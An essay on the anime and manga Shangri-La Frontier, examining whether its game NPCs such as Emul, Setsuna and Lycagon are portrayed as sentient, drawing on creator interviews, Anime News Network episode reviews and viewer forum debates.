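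Fuji seems more interested in the NPCs as company. When Bolts asks whether the two men would play the game if it existed, Katarina talks about fighting and making weapons. Fuji says the game has a lot of AI, so he might spend his time talking to NPCs, especially in the third town, which has many interesting ones. By "AI" he may mean only that the computer runs many characters, which is also how people in the series use the word.

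Fuji is responsible for much of Emul's charm in the manga and the anime. Katarina had a firm idea of how Sunraku should look but gave no descriptions of the others, so Fuji designed them to his own taste. He says the rabbits are the most fun to draw, both individually and as a tribe. Wethermon was the hardest, because cracks spread over his body and his aura leaks out of them.

Bolts also asks about the design philosophy behind the game's "NPCs, monsters, and bosses". Fuji answers only about the monsters. He first pictures the high point of a fight, including which part of the creature Sunraku must hold on to, and then designs a body that allows it. Neither he nor Katarina explains how an NPC decides what to say.

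AnimeNew's *Shangri-La Frontier creators discuss the complexity of its story* gives extracts from the creators' interview with the streaming service Crunchyroll at Japan Expo in Paris. In them, Katarina says that each character hides something, and that the people behind the game's company have "rather complicated ideas". That could hint at a secret about the NPCs, but it fits Tsukuri and Amachi's quarrel over Wethermon equally well. Fuji explains that he uses black ink freely for daily life but saves it for the monsters inside the game, which makes Emul's world brighter on the page than Rakuro's.

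### A theory and its retraction

MrAJCosplay, also known as Bolts, reviewed the anime for Anime News Network and suspected for much of the first season that the NPCs were more than programs. MrAJCosplay's *Shangri-La Frontier Episodes 1-3* already shows this suspicion, calling the NPCs "way more sophisticated than your standard AI" and noting some looming shots of the company that makes the game. The reviewer was enjoying a story with no major stakes and worried that it might eventually take "the generic route".

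Episode 10 ends by revealing that NPCs, unlike players, do not respawn. In *Shangri-La Frontier Episode 10*, MrAJCosplay adds this to the earlier hints and predicts a possible twist, "that they are sentient". Permanent death is poor evidence of sentience, because a programmer can delete a character for good as easily as bring her back, whether or not she feels anything.

Three episodes later the theory changed. MrAJCosplay bet that Setsuna was a dead person locked in the game's code, and wondered whether the fight with Wethermon would upset the whole premise. Under this theory Setsuna would have a human mind, whereas a sentient program would be a new kind of mind.

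In *Shangri-La Frontier Episode 19*, the reviewer writes that Setsuna's farewell seemed to confirm that a Setsuna in the real world had made an AI copy of herself. The reviewer adds that many other NPCs might be real people or copies of them, which would explain why they are so sophisticated. But the reviewer is puzzled that Sunraku and his friends hardly react to the revelation.

According to The Review Geek's recap of the episode, Setsuna thanks the players on behalf of "Setsuna of the past" and calls herself a remnant produced by that woman's feelings for Wethermon. She most likely means the game's own lost age, so the players would have no reason to be shocked.

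The next episode showed the developers scrambling to deal with Wethermon's early defeat, and the reviewer gave up the theory. *Shangri-La Frontier Episode 20* begins, "I feel like an idiot." The game is just a video game after all, though a very advanced one with exceptionally detailed backstories and behaviour for its NPCs. MrAJCosplay blames a habit of overanalysing and the influence of other stories about virtual worlds, which had made a dark secret seem likely.

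The developers' scene is a good reason to drop the idea of trapped people. It is a weaker reason to drop the prediction from episode 10, since a company could write a program without knowing whether it feels anything. The review drops both as if they were the same idea.

By the end of the season, the complaint had changed. *Shangri-La Frontier Episode 25* praises a scene in which Bilac tells Sunraku to remember that his actions have consequences, but finds the finale aimless and padded. The reviewer asks why anyone should care about the world's lore if the show barely gets into it. The published interview with Katarina and Fuji came out about six months later and contains no question about sentience.

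### NPCs in the second season

MrAJCosplay's second-season reviews mention the NPCs often, but mostly as characters or as parts of a quest. *Shangri-La Frontier Season 2 Episode 28* praises the English dub for giving each rabbit its own way of speaking, such as Bilac's slight Southern accent, and the reviewer feels that these touches make the world bigger. *Shangri-La Frontier Season 2 Episode 40* describes one of the reviewer's favourite jokes in the whole show, in which the anime skips a fight with a minor boss because Emul, from whose point of view the scene is told, fainted halfway and can't remember how it went.

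Bilac's change of class had been a plot point for about ten episodes, but it happened off-screen. *Shangri-La Frontier Season 2 Episode 31* complains that the anime missed a chance to show how an NPC changes class or improves her abilities, which the reviewer imagines must work differently than it does for players. Showing this would have given some idea of how much of Bilac's career the designers had planned.

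Lycagon the wolf gets the most attention. During a long fight in the middle of the season, it grows more aggressive towards Psyger-0, a powerful player on Sunraku's side. *Shangri-La Frontier Season 2 Episode 38* interprets this as a sign that its AI is learning. In the following episode, the players defeat the wolf and learn it was only a shadow of the real Lycagon, who has been watching from elsewhere. *Shangri-La Frontier Season 2 Episode 39* notes how often the camera dwelt on the wolf's changing expressions, and suggests that the players survived because they earned Lycagon's respect.

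Two episodes later, the anime cuts to the developers and reveals that Lycagon's AI was fine-tuned during the fight. *Shangri-La Frontier Season 2 Episode 41* says this might count as cheating but that the scene has little point, since Sunraku's side won anyway. The scene matters more for judging the wolf, because some of what looked like learning may have been someone at the company changing its settings, and the players had no way to tell the difference.

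*Shangri-La Frontier Season 2 Episode 45* suggests that Ctarnidd, another Colossus, is more than a mindless monster and describes it as operating like a deity that uses players for entertainment. The description is striking because a game's characters are supposed to entertain its players, but the review moves on to how anyone could beat something so large.

### What viewers talk about

Other English-language critics have said little about what the NPCs are. Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Season Review* (2025) describes Emul as Sunraku's "leporine guide", and But Why Tho? calls her a trusty, cute companion. *Shangri-La Frontier: Season 2* (2025), a review on the blog Nick the Movie Critic, sums up the show as "Chillax" and praises it because nobody has to save the world and the players are just having fun.

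The forum threads attached to MrAJCosplay's reviews also contain little sustained comment on the sentience question. But in December 2023, in Anime News Network's *EP. REVIEW* (2023), a viewer called Cryten compared the series to an isekai because of the NPCs' fleshed-out personalities and "the question of sentience". Another viewer, Emerje, replied to a different part of the post, about whether the game creates new NPCs for each player who starts a quest.

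Emerje theorizes that the important NPCs already exist, and that the game puts players in their path and writes a scenario to suit. Emerje also suspects that the huge computer shown in the anime can make up storylines as needed, though the anime doesn't confirm this. Setsuna's remark that Pencilgon has brought a different group this time fits the theory that the NPCs already exist, since it implies that the same Setsuna meets every visitor.

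A few months later, viewers on Anime News Network's forum were debating why players consider the game so good. Covnam suggested it might be how "alive" the world is, and thought the AI seemed quite good outside the scripted events, though nobody knew how it compared with other games of that time. SteelBlaidd answered that the game had earned its reputation through its graphics, its balanced combat and the freedom it gives players. In the same post, SteelBlaidd wrote that Pencilgon is in love with Setsuna, which is more than Pencilgon admits in the grotto.

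Most of the praise is for how the series portrays gaming. One viewer, NeverConvex, usually loathes anime that borrow from games but was pleased to hear the characters correctly use the term "hit box" (the area of a body that an attack has to touch). Others thought the author was obviously a gamer.

Less keen viewers often felt that the show lacked danger. On Anime News Network's forum, stefand gave up after one episode because the worst that could happen to the hero was a return to the last save point. Terraziel replied that a threat of real death makes a story less tense, since everyone knows the author won't kill the hero. Viewers resumed the argument in the second season, when Lycagon killed the leader of a clan of animal lovers. NeverConvex wrote on the same forum that her long death scene could have been gutting, but that knowing she was only an avatar spoiled it. Another viewer strongly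 disagreed.

None of them mentions Emul, although her death would be permanent. MrAJCosplay does notice this in the fight with the wolf, and finds it cute that Sunraku tries harder once she is there, because she could be deleted. She can give a fight stakes that the players can't, whether or not the audience thinks she has a mind.

Emul came second in the manga's popularity poll and third in the English one. Rina Hidaka, who plays her in Japanese, has won praise for her ad-libs, which suit the part because an ordinary NPC would never improvise a line.
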